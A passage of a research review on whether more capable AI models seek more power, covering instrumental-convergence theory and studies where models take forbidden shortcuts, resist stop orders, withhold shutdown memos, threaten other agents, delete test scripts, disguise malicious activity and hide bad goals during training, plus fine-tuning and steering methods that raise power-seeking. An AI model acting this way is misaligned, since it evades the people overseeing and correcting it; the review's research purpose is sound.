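The opposing view starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, which researchers call instrumental convergence. The idea goes back to Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. According to Tarsney, they also expected agents to protect their present goals. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) applies the idea to agents that plan and understand their situation well, so it need not apply to a program that only sorts photographs.

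The computer scientist Stuart Russell put the argument to LeCun in a Facebook thread, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance that the human would switch it off.

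Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the human would switch the robot off with probability q, and pressing the button costs the robot c. Leaving the human alone is worth 1 − q on average, and pressing the button is worth 1 − c. The robot should therefore press it if

q > c.

In Russell's example c is zero, so any risk of interference is enough. The calculation doesn't include any emotion or liking for power.

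LeCun and Zador mostly replied, in effect, that c would be large. LeCun said that designers would put safeguards in the objective, just as they put brakes in cars, and would add more if something went wrong. If the objective treats disabling a person as a loss of 1,000 coffees, the robot never presses the button. Zador pointed out that people might retaliate, or build other robots to protect themselves, so attacking them would be risky.

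Russell answered that people already give powerful systems the wrong objectives. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, no longer chose what to show people by maximizing clicks. Russell took this as proof that the original objective had been wrong, but LeCun thought it proved companies can correct such mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9 per cent chance of getting AI systems' values right, but that Russell would not.

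Russell was right that an agent can seek power without having a drive for it. This refutes the argument that AI systems won't seek power because they didn't evolve. But his coffee robot example doesn't show that c will be small in real agents, and LeCun was right that much depends on the objective. LeCun also noted that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. Russell's argument is therefore most worrying for agents with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

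### A choice between one outcome and three

Turner and colleagues tried to put the argument on a mathematical footing. A small example shows how their result works. An agent can turn left and shut down permanently, or turn right into a hall and then settle in any one of three rooms. Nobody knows what the agent's goal is, so we treat the values it gives to the four end states as independent draws from the same distribution. Each state is then equally likely to be the best. Three of them are on the right, so turning right is best three times in four. With k rooms, the probability is

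k / (k + 1),

which is about 91 per cent for ten rooms.

Turner and colleagues' theorem starts with any set of values and covers every way of shuffling them among the states, so it doesn't require independent draws. For example, an agent that gives shutdown a value of 9 and the rooms 5, 2 and 1 should shut down. Of the 24 ways to shuffle these four numbers, six put the 9 on shutdown and 18 put it on a room, so most of the shuffled agents should turn right.

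In environments with suitable symmetries, the theorem guarantees that at least half of the shuffles favour the action with more options. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli strengthened this result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), proving that avoiding shutdown is best for at least three quarters of the shuffles in a small environment much like this one. They suggest that in Pac-Man, dying immediately would be best for perhaps only one goal in a million.

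Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it, roughly, as the value of the best future an agent could secure, averaged over many possible goals. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5 and the hall has 0.75. Turning right therefore counts as power-seeking, even if the agent only wants to sit in one of the rooms. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power in this sense in order to save the whales.

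The preference for the hall also weakens quickly if reaching it carries a penalty. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, a penalty of 0.25 reduces the chance that turning right is best from 75 per cent to about 50, and one of 0.5 reduces it to about 27. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the human example of trying to become a billionaire, which would take too much time and would probably fail.

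### Are an AI agent's goals anything like random?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems concern agents that act optimally in simple, fully observable environments, which real agents rarely do. They also note that designers usually try to specify good goals. This makes some shuffles much more likely than others, so a result that holds for three quarters of the shuffles may not hold for three quarters of the agents that companies build.

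*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals that fit an agent's behaviour in training. Its example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behaviour fitted two goals equally well, getting the coin and reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

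Krakovna and Kramar considered an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can either shut down or reach n states that it could keep revisiting. They proved that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compatible with the agent's training favour avoiding shutdown. This is the same fraction as in the example with rooms, and for much the same reason. Training does not restrict the values of states that the agent never encountered, so those values can still be shuffled freely.

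The proof assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that this goal is chosen at random from those compatible with its training, that the agent cares enough about the distant future, and that it can't get back to any state it saw in training. Krakovna and Kramar list these as simplifications for later work to relax. Random choice seems the least realistic assumption. Even in CoinRun, the agent learned a simple goal closely related to its training. An agent that had often accepted shutdown in training might also accept it in a new situation.

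Thorstad makes a similar objection with a human example. Someone who would help an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. If the values this person places on the four acts were shuffled at random, a crime would usually rank highest. That doesn't mean the helper was lucky to turn out decent, because upbringing doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad argues that training won't either if an AI system is at all good at learning values.

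Thorstad also shows that the result depends on how we count outcomes. Suppose that instead of shutting down, the agent in the earlier example enters a "Dreamland" of nine states, where it only counts sheep and can never leave. There are now nine end states on the left and three on the right, so turning right is best only a quarter of the time. If counting states reliably predicted what agents will do, engineers could make most agents harmless by offering them Dreamland. But counting states is a poor guide if a sensible agent would regard all nine as much the same.

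Dreamland gives a good reason not to treat "three in four" as a forecast, but it doesn't answer Russell's argument. An agent that cares only about delivering coffee would see no difference between the nine dreams and would avoid them all for the same reason it avoids shutdown.

### Having more options and having more power

Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument and still finds little reason to expect power-seeking. In a one-off choice between two actions with fixed consequences, an agent with random goals is equally likely to prefer either. The example with rooms shows why. Turning right has an advantage only because the agent can choose its room later, and it would have none if a coin or die picked the room.

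People who worry about instrumental convergence could reply that they have later choices in mind, since resources are useful for what an agent does next. Gallow partly agrees, and finds that random agents are biased towards actions that give them more choices later. But more choices can have drawbacks, such as time spent deciding or resentment from others, and they aren't the same as resources or control. Gallow also finds a bias towards actions that leave less to chance. This could even count against survival, since keeping a new and disruptive agent running may make the future less predictable.

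Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving the agent's present desires. LeCun relied on people being able to correct an agent's objective, but an agent with the wrong objective would then have some reason to resist the correction. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

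Tarsney defends a limited version of instrumental convergence. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. But many positions can't be ranked this way. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

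| Agent's goal | Chance of success in A | Chance of success in B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one terrible outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Bring about one wonderful outcome | 11% | 25% |

A cautious agent should choose position A, and an ambitious agent should choose position B. Neither position offers more power in general, so we can't use a theory of power-seeking to predict the choice unless we know something about the agent's goal.

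This problem disappears for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, because no position is better for any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power. It is much less informative about agents surrounded by rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and may rule out other good things, such as a quiet private life.

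Even an agent that seeks some power may stop well short of taking over. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI agents with countries, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, partly because they may care a little about the people in those competitors. Thorstad distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently, and argues that the existing theorems don't establish that agents would want that much.

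### What training might add

On a third view, the relationship between capability and power-seeking depends on what training rewards and what a model learns from human writing. Turner, who led the 2021 work on the theorems, argued in *Intrinsic power seeking* (2024) that training might give agents a desire for power. Companies will train agents to finish tasks reliably, and many tasks involve gaining power, such as a larger budget or more permissions. Each success strengthens the internal processes that led to it. Some of those processes may come to favour gaining power for the agent even when it has no use for it.

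The writer Gwern replied that this sounds like ordinary instrumental power-seeking. On this view, an agent that buys a little spare computing power "to be safe" is being prudent, like someone who buys insurance. Turner answered that such an agent need not be seeking power as part of any larger plan. Another commenter suggested that an agent might seek too much power because doing so had worked so often before.

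The two explanations predict different behavior when power is plainly useless. A prudent agent should leave it alone, while an agent with the acquired taste for power that Turner describes should still take it, like the nurse who wants to run the ward even after someone else has fixed the rota. So far this is only an argument about how training might work, without evidence that it does work this way.

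AI systems didn't evolve, as LeCun and Zador point out, but language models learn from text written by people who did. That text contains plenty of ambition as well as moral reasoning, so training on it could make models more or less likely to seek power. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, on the grounds that this would cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad expects more capable systems, with broader training, to be less likely to pursue one goal at the expense of everything else.

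But a model that gives the right answer in conversation may still act differently when it has a task to finish. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cyber-security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model invented several identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie calls this anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals. A single case can't show how common such behaviour is, but it does show that a capable model can tell right from wrong and still act badly.

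Training could also hide the problem. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests that an agent with bad goals might behave well in training to avoid a penalty. The reward for behaving well would then reinforce the bad goals, and the agent might seek power only after training ended.

### How far does the comparison with people go?

LeCun and Zador add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Dominance and intelligence are indeed only weakly correlated in people, but this says little about agents far outside the human range of ability. Suppose that taking control of a company would be worth 100 to someone, and that a failed attempt would cost them 50. If p is their chance of success, they should try only if

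100p > 50(1 − p),

which means that p must be above one third. If the least able person has a 1 per cent chance and the ablest has 20 per cent, nobody should try, and ability makes no difference. An agent with a 60 per cent chance should try, even if it values power no more than they do. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a flat relationship among people could change abruptly beyond the human range.

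People also have reasons for restraint that an AI agent may lack. They have rivals, they fear punishment, and many are content with a comfortable home and an interesting job. Their time is limited, whereas a company can run many copies of an AI agent at once. LeCun himself said that laws and education keep people's behaviour in line. If so, laws and education partly explain why able people lack interest in power, and AI agents would need something equivalent.

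Some of these differences may make AI agents less dangerous. Companies can restrict an agent's permissions and inspect its work more closely than any employer could with a person, and designers can give it a goal it can finish. Gallow also warns against assuming that a superintelligent agent would sacrifice little to gain power, because what counts as a sacrifice depends on the agent's goals. An agent whose only goal is to calculate digits of π may treat every second spent on anything else as a loss.

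Another reason for caution is that an AI agent could resist people's control without a drive to dominate. In the studies of people, many of the participants who paid to keep control did so only to prevent interference, and Russell's robot acts for the same reason.

### What would each view predict?

The three views differ on when power-seeking should increase. None gives exact numbers, and the table shows the simplest version of each.

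| View | More capable agents | Tasks where power is more useful | Changes in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence brings no drive (LeCun and Zador) | No general increase | At most a small increase, because safeguards outweigh the benefit | Simple safeguards remove most power-seeking |
| Almost any goal gives a reason (Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell) | An increase, because abler agents see more uses for power and are more likely to get it | A large increase, and little power-seeking where power is useless | Changing the goal makes little difference unless the new goal makes power costly or unnecessary |
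| Training decides (Turner's 2024 argument and related views) | An increase or a decrease, depending on how the agents were trained | Some power-seeking even where power is useless, if training has created a taste for it | Large differences between equally capable agents |

Comparing weaker and stronger models can't easily show which of these views is right. If stronger models seek more power, they may have identified more uses for it, but their makers may also have trained them on more tasks that reward gaining it. If stronger models seek less, they may have better values or better safeguards.

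A more informative test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could give the same agent two versions of a task, one where administrator rights would help and one where they plainly wouldn't. If the agent takes the rights only when they help, it is probably seeking power as a means. If it takes them in both versions, and clearly understands that they are useless in the second, Turner's explanation becomes more likely. If it takes them in neither, even though they would help in the first and nobody has forbidden it, that would be evidence for LeCun and Zador's view.

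## Do more capable language models seek more power?

There is no clear evidence that more capable language models seek more power. In most tests, knowing who developed a model is a better guide to its behaviour than knowing how capable it is. But the tests compare few models, and power-seeking is rare in the most realistic ones, so the tests could easily have missed a modest relationship between capability and power-seeking.

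### What models say, and how they play games

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues published the first large comparison of power-seeking in language models of different sizes. They gave the models multiple-choice questions similar to the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure explicit power motives. Larger models more often chose answers that expressed a desire to acquire resources or preserve their goals.

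Later work showed that models' answers are a poor guide to their behaviour. In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) warned 12 models against using a harmful tool. When asked whether the rules forbade it, the models answered yes more than 99 per cent of the time. Under pressure, they still used it in 10.5 to 79 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model.

Models don't reliably talk more about self-preservation when they reason for longer, either. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tests of the same models at different reasoning lengths. Only Claude Sonnet 4 consistently expressed more desire to survive with longer reasoning, and it often expressed doubt about whether that desire was real.

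In 2023, Alexander Pan and colleagues tested models' actions rather than their answers with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark (a standard set of tests) made up of text adventure games. As *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) explains, the power score adds up a player's effects on physical energy, money, other characters' well-being and social status. A good player can therefore raise the score just by earning the money that the story offers, which isn't power-seeking in the sense of taking more than the task needs.

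In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety scores like this one depend on general capability. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then compared how chat models ranked on capability and on safety. For MACHIAVELLI's power score, where higher scores mean safer behaviour, the rank correlation was −0.46, so more capable models generally gained more power in the games. More capable models also tended to be more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (−0.67), but they tended to do better on a test of moral knowledge (0.82).

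This is probably the best early evidence that power-seeking grows with capability, but it isn't strong. If all 26 chat models in the study played the games, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7 in size. Ren and colleagues also note that the models' MACHIAVELLI scores didn't differ much. The models ranged from a tiny version of Qwen 1.5 to Mixtral 8x22B, all far weaker than the models companies now use as agents. Newer tests give agents ordinary work and check what they take beyond what the work requires.

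### Running a server

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put each of seven models in charge of a Linux server in an isolated test environment. Each model worked through the same ten tasks in one long conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. One task was to create an account that could only read the server's logs. A model that also gave itself unrestricted access to the system would be seeking power.

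The instructions varied in two ways. Half of the runs included a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests that checked its work. Half of the runs with the threat, and half of those without it, included a notice that reviewers would look for shortcuts. Azarm and colleagues ran each of the four combinations ten times, so each model attempted 400 tasks, for a total of 2,800 across all models.

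Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge, flagged 51 of these tasks for power-seeking. Human reviewers confirmed 40, and Azarm and colleagues used the 11 false alarms to correct the rates. In the table, the numbers of flagged tasks are calculated from the published averages, and the completion rates are the lowest and highest across the four conditions.

| Model | Tasks completed | Flagged tasks (of 400) | Corrected rate | Resistance to stopping (0 to 1) |
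|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75–81% | 6 | 1.0% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 57–75% | 8 | 1.5% | 0.34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42–44% | 5 | 0.8% | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 31–43% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20–38% | 3 | 0.3% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 | – | 5 | 0.8% | 0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 24 | 5.6% | 0.03 |

Opus 4.6 completed the most tasks but had a corrected rate of only 1.0 per cent, so a very capable agent need not seek much power. Grok 4 Fast had the cleanest record, but GPT-5-mini completed fewer tasks and had a slightly less clean record. These figures, from Azarm and colleagues, contradict their statement that Grok 4 Fast completed the fewest tasks, which would suggest that its restraint came from weakness.

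Still, the table gives slight evidence of a link between capability and power-seeking. Among the five models with completion rates, those with higher completion rates tended to have higher power-seeking rates, with a rank correlation of 0.8 if we use the middle of each range. Each company's main model also has a higher power-seeking rate than its lighter one: GPT-5.2 is above GPT-5-mini, Grok 4 above Grok 4 Fast, and Gemini 2.5 Pro above Gemini 2.5 Flash.

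Neither pattern is convincing. Five unrelated pairs of scores would line up at least that well about one time in 15, and three pairs of models would all lean that way by chance one time in eight. Very few tasks were flagged, too. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, for example, differ by only five flagged tasks out of 400.

Gemini 2.5 Pro has by far the highest rate of power-seeking, but this partly reflects confusion. The models could see the names of all ten tasks. After finishing one, Gemini 2.5 Pro often started on the next without waiting for instructions, and guessed from the name what to do. Azarm and colleagues call this hallucination, but they counted it as power-seeking. Starting early does go beyond the assigned task, but doing so by mistake isn't an attempt to gain control.

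The threat of termination didn't increase power-seeking overall. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks when the instructions contained neither the threat nor the oversight notice, 7 with the threat alone, 15 with the notice alone and 15 with both. But Opus 4.6 did react to the threat. When its pass rate fell below 70 per cent, it often went back to repair earlier tasks and openly gave the threshold as its reason.

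### Do agents seek power when they struggle?

The judge flagged power-seeking in 8.7 per cent of attempts that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. Azarm and colleagues treat the number of turns as a rough measure of difficulty. When they allowed for differences between tasks, the odds of power-seeking rose by about 22 per cent with each extra turn.

If agents seek power mainly when they are stuck, greater capability might reduce power-seeking, since more capable agents get stuck less often. But longer attempts also give an agent more opportunities to do something wrong, at least 3.6 times as many in 18 turns as in five. Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempts were probably also longer because of the flagged behaviour itself, since it did work nobody had requested. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 each showed a clear link between longer attempts and flagged behaviour.

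Some agents give up quickly when they get stuck. Grok 4 Fast usually tried a hard task for four or five turns before moving on. It never looked at the files used to test its work, so it had little chance to cheat. GPT-5.2 kept going, and in one case deleted a test script after struggling for 15 turns. Azarm and colleagues count this as gaming the test rather than power-seeking, but it shows that persistence can look like good or bad character depending on how an agent uses the extra time.

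### Orders to stop

Azarm and colleagues scored resistance to being stopped separately, and the models rank differently on it. Partway through some runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert containing an order to abandon its task and a code from its original instructions. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 per cent of these alerts and GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent, while the lighter models almost never rejected them.

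Opus 4.6 argued that the alert was a trick because it arrived as a user message. Azarm and colleagues sent it that way because they could not send a Claude model a system message mid-conversation. An administrator who doubts an unexpected order may just be careful, but an agent that carries on after a genuine order to stop is keeping control it no longer has permission to use. Azarm and colleagues' definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. If we count these refusals as power-seeking, the more capable models mostly did worse, although Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely refused.

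Apart from the refusals, the corrected rates could also be too low because the correction doesn't account for power-seeking that the judge missed. The human reviewers checked 51 tasks that the judge hadn't flagged, then an unstated number more, and found no power-seeking. Even with none in 51, nearly 6 per cent of the unflagged tasks could involve power-seeking, several times the measured rate.

### When the honest route fails

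Earlier in 2026, *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko) tested ten models, most of them newer, on seven tasks that each offered an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team is about to run out of cloud credits. The agent can reduce the team's usage and request an extension, or take credits from another team, which normally requires the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to disable shutdown controls or use an account with higher privileges.

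Each task had eight variants, which changed things like the stakes, the clarity of the rules and whether anyone was watching. Each model attempted every variant three times, for a total of 168 runs per model. A program checked the state of the computer afterwards, for example to see whether the credits had moved, so the results depended much less on a judge's opinion than those of the server study.

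The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The policy allowed the shortcut in two of the variants, so not all of these runs were violations. The published differences between variants imply that at least 16 of them came from one of those two variants.

Gemini 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent. Together they accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. None of the other models exceeded 6.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut at all. (Zero in 168 runs is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2 per cent.)

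Inability is unlikely to explain these differences, because the agents completed 98.9 per cent of the tasks when the official procedure was open. Comparisons between models from the same company also don't suggest that stronger models take more shortcuts. Google's two models took shortcuts about equally often. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 took none, so they can't have taken more than the weaker GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6.

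But with such high completion rates, the tasks can't rank the models by ability, so they can't show whether more capable models take more shortcuts. A relationship might appear on harder tasks, or in a group that included much weaker models.

Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, raising the rate of shortcuts by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 extra cases in 210 runs. In the task about cloud credits, GPT-5.5 cut the team's usage, reported that the team was still 500 credits short, and left the problem unsolved. GLM-5.1 took the same official steps, then moved 500 credits from another team and said finance could sort it out later. Both agents had access to the transfer tool, but only GLM-5.1 chose to use it.

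Higher stakes had no comparable effect, but the shortcut's usefulness did. When the policy allowed the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task than if it did. This suggests that they took shortcuts mostly to finish the task and had no particular preference for shortcuts themselves.

Stronger models may be just as ready as weaker ones to take a shortcut, but better at following a clear rule against it. In a small follow-up on the Gemini models, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with the official procedure blocked. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in seven of nine runs and Gemini 3 Flash, the weaker model, in six of nine. After a general reminder to report obstacles instead of breaking the rules, Gemini 3.1 Pro never took it, but Gemini 3 Flash still did in four runs. With only nine runs each, these results are no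 more than a hint of a difference.

### Does the developer matter more than capability?

A Google model had the highest rate in both studies. Perhaps power-seeking depends more on how a company trains its models than on how capable they are.

Sehwag and colleagues' results support this. In their 5,874 scenarios, an agent could in theory complete its task with either a safe tool or a harmful one, but the safe tool always returned an error. The agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, some warning of deadlines or financial losses and others promising it more authority. The researchers gave every agent the tools and told it what they did, so the choice depended little on skill.

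OpenAI's o3 used the harmful tool in 10.5 per cent of scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 79 per cent. In the scenarios closest to power-seeking, which involved actions such as acquiring resources or dominating other agents, the figures were 8.8 and 90.5 per cent. Scores hardly correlated (about 0.10) with the models' rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. Sehwag and colleagues describe the direction of this correlation inconsistently, and with only 12 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

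Differences between developers were much larger. Google's three models scored between 68 and 79 per cent, and OpenAI's four scored between 10.5 and 46.1 per cent. Across the five companies, the developer accounts for about 71 per cent of the variation in scores, but with so few models per company, it would account for 36 per cent on average even if it made no difference.

Some of the lower scores may also come from models reacting to suspicious words rather than from a stable tendency to avoid harm. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences, OpenAI's o4-mini used it in 59.3 per cent of scenarios, up from 15.8 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4 used it in 47.1 per cent, up from 12.2 per cent.

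The largest study is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran 23 models through 11 scenarios, for more than 600,000 runs in total, and varied 12 features of the scenarios. Six of these, such as a threat to replace the model, were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. The other six, such as the date, were not strategic. The study also sorted the models into four capability groups, mostly by how long a task each could complete.

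Strategic features explained about half of what the researchers could predict about misbehaviour, and this share showed no clear trend as capability increased. More capable models reacted more strongly when their goals conflicted with those of the people they worked for. But the strongest reactions came from recent Claude models that held back an email and asked the user for clarification. This behaviour may be innocent.

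These findings are about what triggers misbehaviour, but the published counts also allow a rough comparison of how often it happens. In three of the scenarios, an AI assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive. One message recommends shutting the assistant down, cancelling its planned improvements or cancelling its wider use, and the assistant can withhold it. The table shows how often models withheld the message, averaged over the three scenarios. Where a company had several models in a group, the table gives the lowest and highest rates.

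| Capability group | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0% | 0% | – | 0.3–1.9% |
| Second | – | under 0.1% | 12.1–21.7% | – |
| Third | 0.6–11.4% | 0–0.5% | – | – |
| Highest | 0–22.5% | 0% | – | – |

A model's developer was a better predictor than its capability of whether it hid the message. OpenAI's nine models almost never did, however capable they were. All three of Google's models often did, though they were only in the second group.

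Among Anthropic's models, the rate of hiding the message first rose with capability and then fell. Claude 3.5 Haiku never hid it, Sonnet 3.7 did so in 0.6 per cent of runs, Opus 4 in 11.4 per cent and Opus 4.1 in 22.5 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 hid it in 5.9 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.5 in none of 787. The first four models alone would have wrongly suggested that power-seeking rises steeply with capability.

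Anthropic may have improved its safety training between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, or the newer models may have detected that they were being tested. Among the models whose reasoning Järviniemi and colleagues could read, recent Claude models most often mentioned that they might be in a test.

The percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real offices, because Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted the scenarios until they saw some misbehaviour and set up about three quarters of the runs to include a conflict between the AI's goals and people's. They also warn against firm conclusions about differences between models. But every model faced the same three scenarios, and the gap between Google's and OpenAI's models is too large to be due to chance.

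Compassion in Machine Learning, a research group, found a similar split in a test of how AI agents treat each other. Each of six models needed a small piece of work from another agent, called Atlas, which politely refused. The model could report failure or keep sending messages, and it labelled each message with the amount of pressure it applied. Models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek threatened Atlas's existence in 89 of 120 conversations, compared with 1 of 60 for Anthropic's two models.

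All six models were highly capable, so a gap that size is hard to explain by ability. But Atlas usually ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, so Anthropic's models were usually dealing with a closely related model and the others weren't. The instructions also said that Atlas would be shut down if the work wasn't done, so some of the "threats" may have been warnings. The researchers say that models still escalated to such threats when the instructions didn't mention the shutdown, though some did so less often.

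Authority made coercion more common. In a version where the models didn't have to label their messages, the four non-Anthropic models threatened Atlas's existence in 109 of 240 conversations when they were its coworker and in 166 of 240 when they were its manager. The models were equally capable in both roles, so the rate of coercion can change substantially without any change in capability.

*AgentMisalignment* is the main exception to the pattern. Across its nine evaluations, larger models were more likely to pursue goals that the people deploying them hadn't intended. But such goals include much more than power, and size isn't the same as capability, since a small recent model can outperform a large old one.

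### Why a relationship could be hidden

The most basic problem is that the studies compare too few models. Researchers would need about 85 unrelated models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between capability and power-seeking. The studies of agents described here each compared between 6 and 23, many of them closely related models from the same few companies.

Low rates of power-seeking make the problem worse. Distinguishing a model that seeks power in 1 per cent of tasks from one that does so in 2 per cent would take about 2,300 tasks per model, and each model attempted only 400 on the server. That difference could matter a great deal to a company that runs millions of tasks.

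The tests also use short tasks, and in many of them an agent has little to gain from extra power. An agent that will finish its work in a few minutes may have little use for control over a server, but one that works for several weeks could benefit a lot from it. The newest models in these comparisons are Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and companies have released stronger ones since.

If more capable models are better at recognizing tests and behave well as a result, this could also hide a relationship between capability and power-seeking. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents clearly recognized a possible test in only 11 of 1,680 runs, and took no shortcut in 10 of those 11. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that it would "fail an alignment test" if it broke the rules. But models don't always behave better when they recognize a possible test. DeepSeek's model noticed that it might be in a test in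 10 of 30 conversations with Atlas, and it tended to make the most extreme threats in those conversations.

Safety training is the hardest problem to get around. Companies may give their most capable models the most safety training, because those models could do the most damage. If capability increases power-seeking and safety training reduces it, the two effects could cancel out, as in the earlier example of the four managers. If a company then made its next model more capable without improving its safety training, that model would seek more power. To separate the two effects, researchers have to vary how they train a single model and see how its behaviour changes.

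## Can training change power-seeking while leaving ability alone?

Training can make a language model express much more desire for power while its writing stays just as fluent. It is less clear whether its other abilities survive, because the power-seeking experiments described here didn't test them. Training for ability may also strengthen unwanted dispositions. The best evidence for this concerns a tendency to do whatever earns a high score, which isn't the same as seeking power.

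Altering one model gives stronger evidence than comparing models from different companies, because differences in data, design and safety training can't explain the result. Researchers need to measure both power-seeking and ability before and after the change, since a model that starts writing about domination may also have become worse at programming. Even if they can increase power-seeking without reducing ability, training that improves ability may still increase power-seeking.

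### Training a model on a power-hungry character

One independent researcher tried this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for programming. The researcher generated 6,000 prompts and replies in which a Machiavellian character deals with workplace situations, and used a second language model to remove examples with openly malicious intent. The researcher then fine-tuned the model, training it further on the remaining examples and changing only two of its 64 layers.

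The test covered five areas, including running a gaming guild, dividing scarce resources and facing a possible shutdown, with 50 to 100 prompts in each. A language model scored every reply from 1 to 100 for covert power-seeking, and separately for open misalignment, meaning malicious, illegal or unethical behaviour. The original model scored low on both. After fine-tuning, it averaged about 54 for power-seeking and 46 for misalignment. The training examples came only from the workplace, so the power-seeking had spread to other areas.

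The researcher concluded that training had increased power-seeking without causing strong general misalignment, but the scores don't support this very well. Misalignment also rose, from a low level to 46. Power-seeking ended eight points higher, but the two scores measure different things, so the gap doesn't show that one trait grew more than the other. For scarce resources, misalignment scored higher than power-seeking, at about 53 compared with 46 if the averages give the five areas equal weight. When asked how to allocate fuel in a global shortage, for example, the model proposed giving priority to essential services while hiding the extent of the shortage from the public.

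Some of the "power-seeking" was also mild. When a user wanted to make money quickly, the model advised becoming indispensable in a niche, which would increase the user's influence, not the model's. Its answer about a possible shutdown was closer to seeking power for itself, since it suggested winning over important people who could argue for keeping it running. But these are all written answers, which are a poor guide to what models do as agents.

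The researcher reported no test of ability. A programming benchmark before and after would have been the obvious check for a programming model.

The researcher also tried to transfer the trait to the original model with steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's internal activations while it runs. For each of the two layers, the vector was

v = μ₁ − μ₀,

where μ₁ is the fine-tuned model's average activation and μ₀ is the original model's. The researcher then replaced each activation h in the original model with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

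Adding exactly the average difference between the two models (α = 1) hardly changed the original model, so fine-tuning had probably done more than shift the average activity in these layers. At α = 3 and α = 5, power-seeking scores rose sharply, but some replies became strange. For example, when asked about scuba diving without training, the model warned against it, added that the user could be persuaded to try it under the model's influence, and then offered a corrected answer. Steering this strong may have damaged the model's general ability, but the researcher again didn't measure it.

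### Making an instruction permanent

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, scored power-seeking and fluency separately. They wanted the effect of a written instruction to last after the instruction was removed. They told a model to behave in a power-seeking way, had it generate questions whose answers the instruction would affect, and recorded its answers. Then they trained the same model to respond that way without the instruction. The training left the original weights fixed and changed only small additions to them.

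A language model then judged the replies to 200 questions that Zhang and colleagues had kept out of training. The table shows the results for the version of Cortex that adds new connections to the model.

| Model | Power-seeking, original | Power-seeking, with instruction | Power-seeking, after training | Fluency, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.8 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.0, 2.0 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0, 2.0 |
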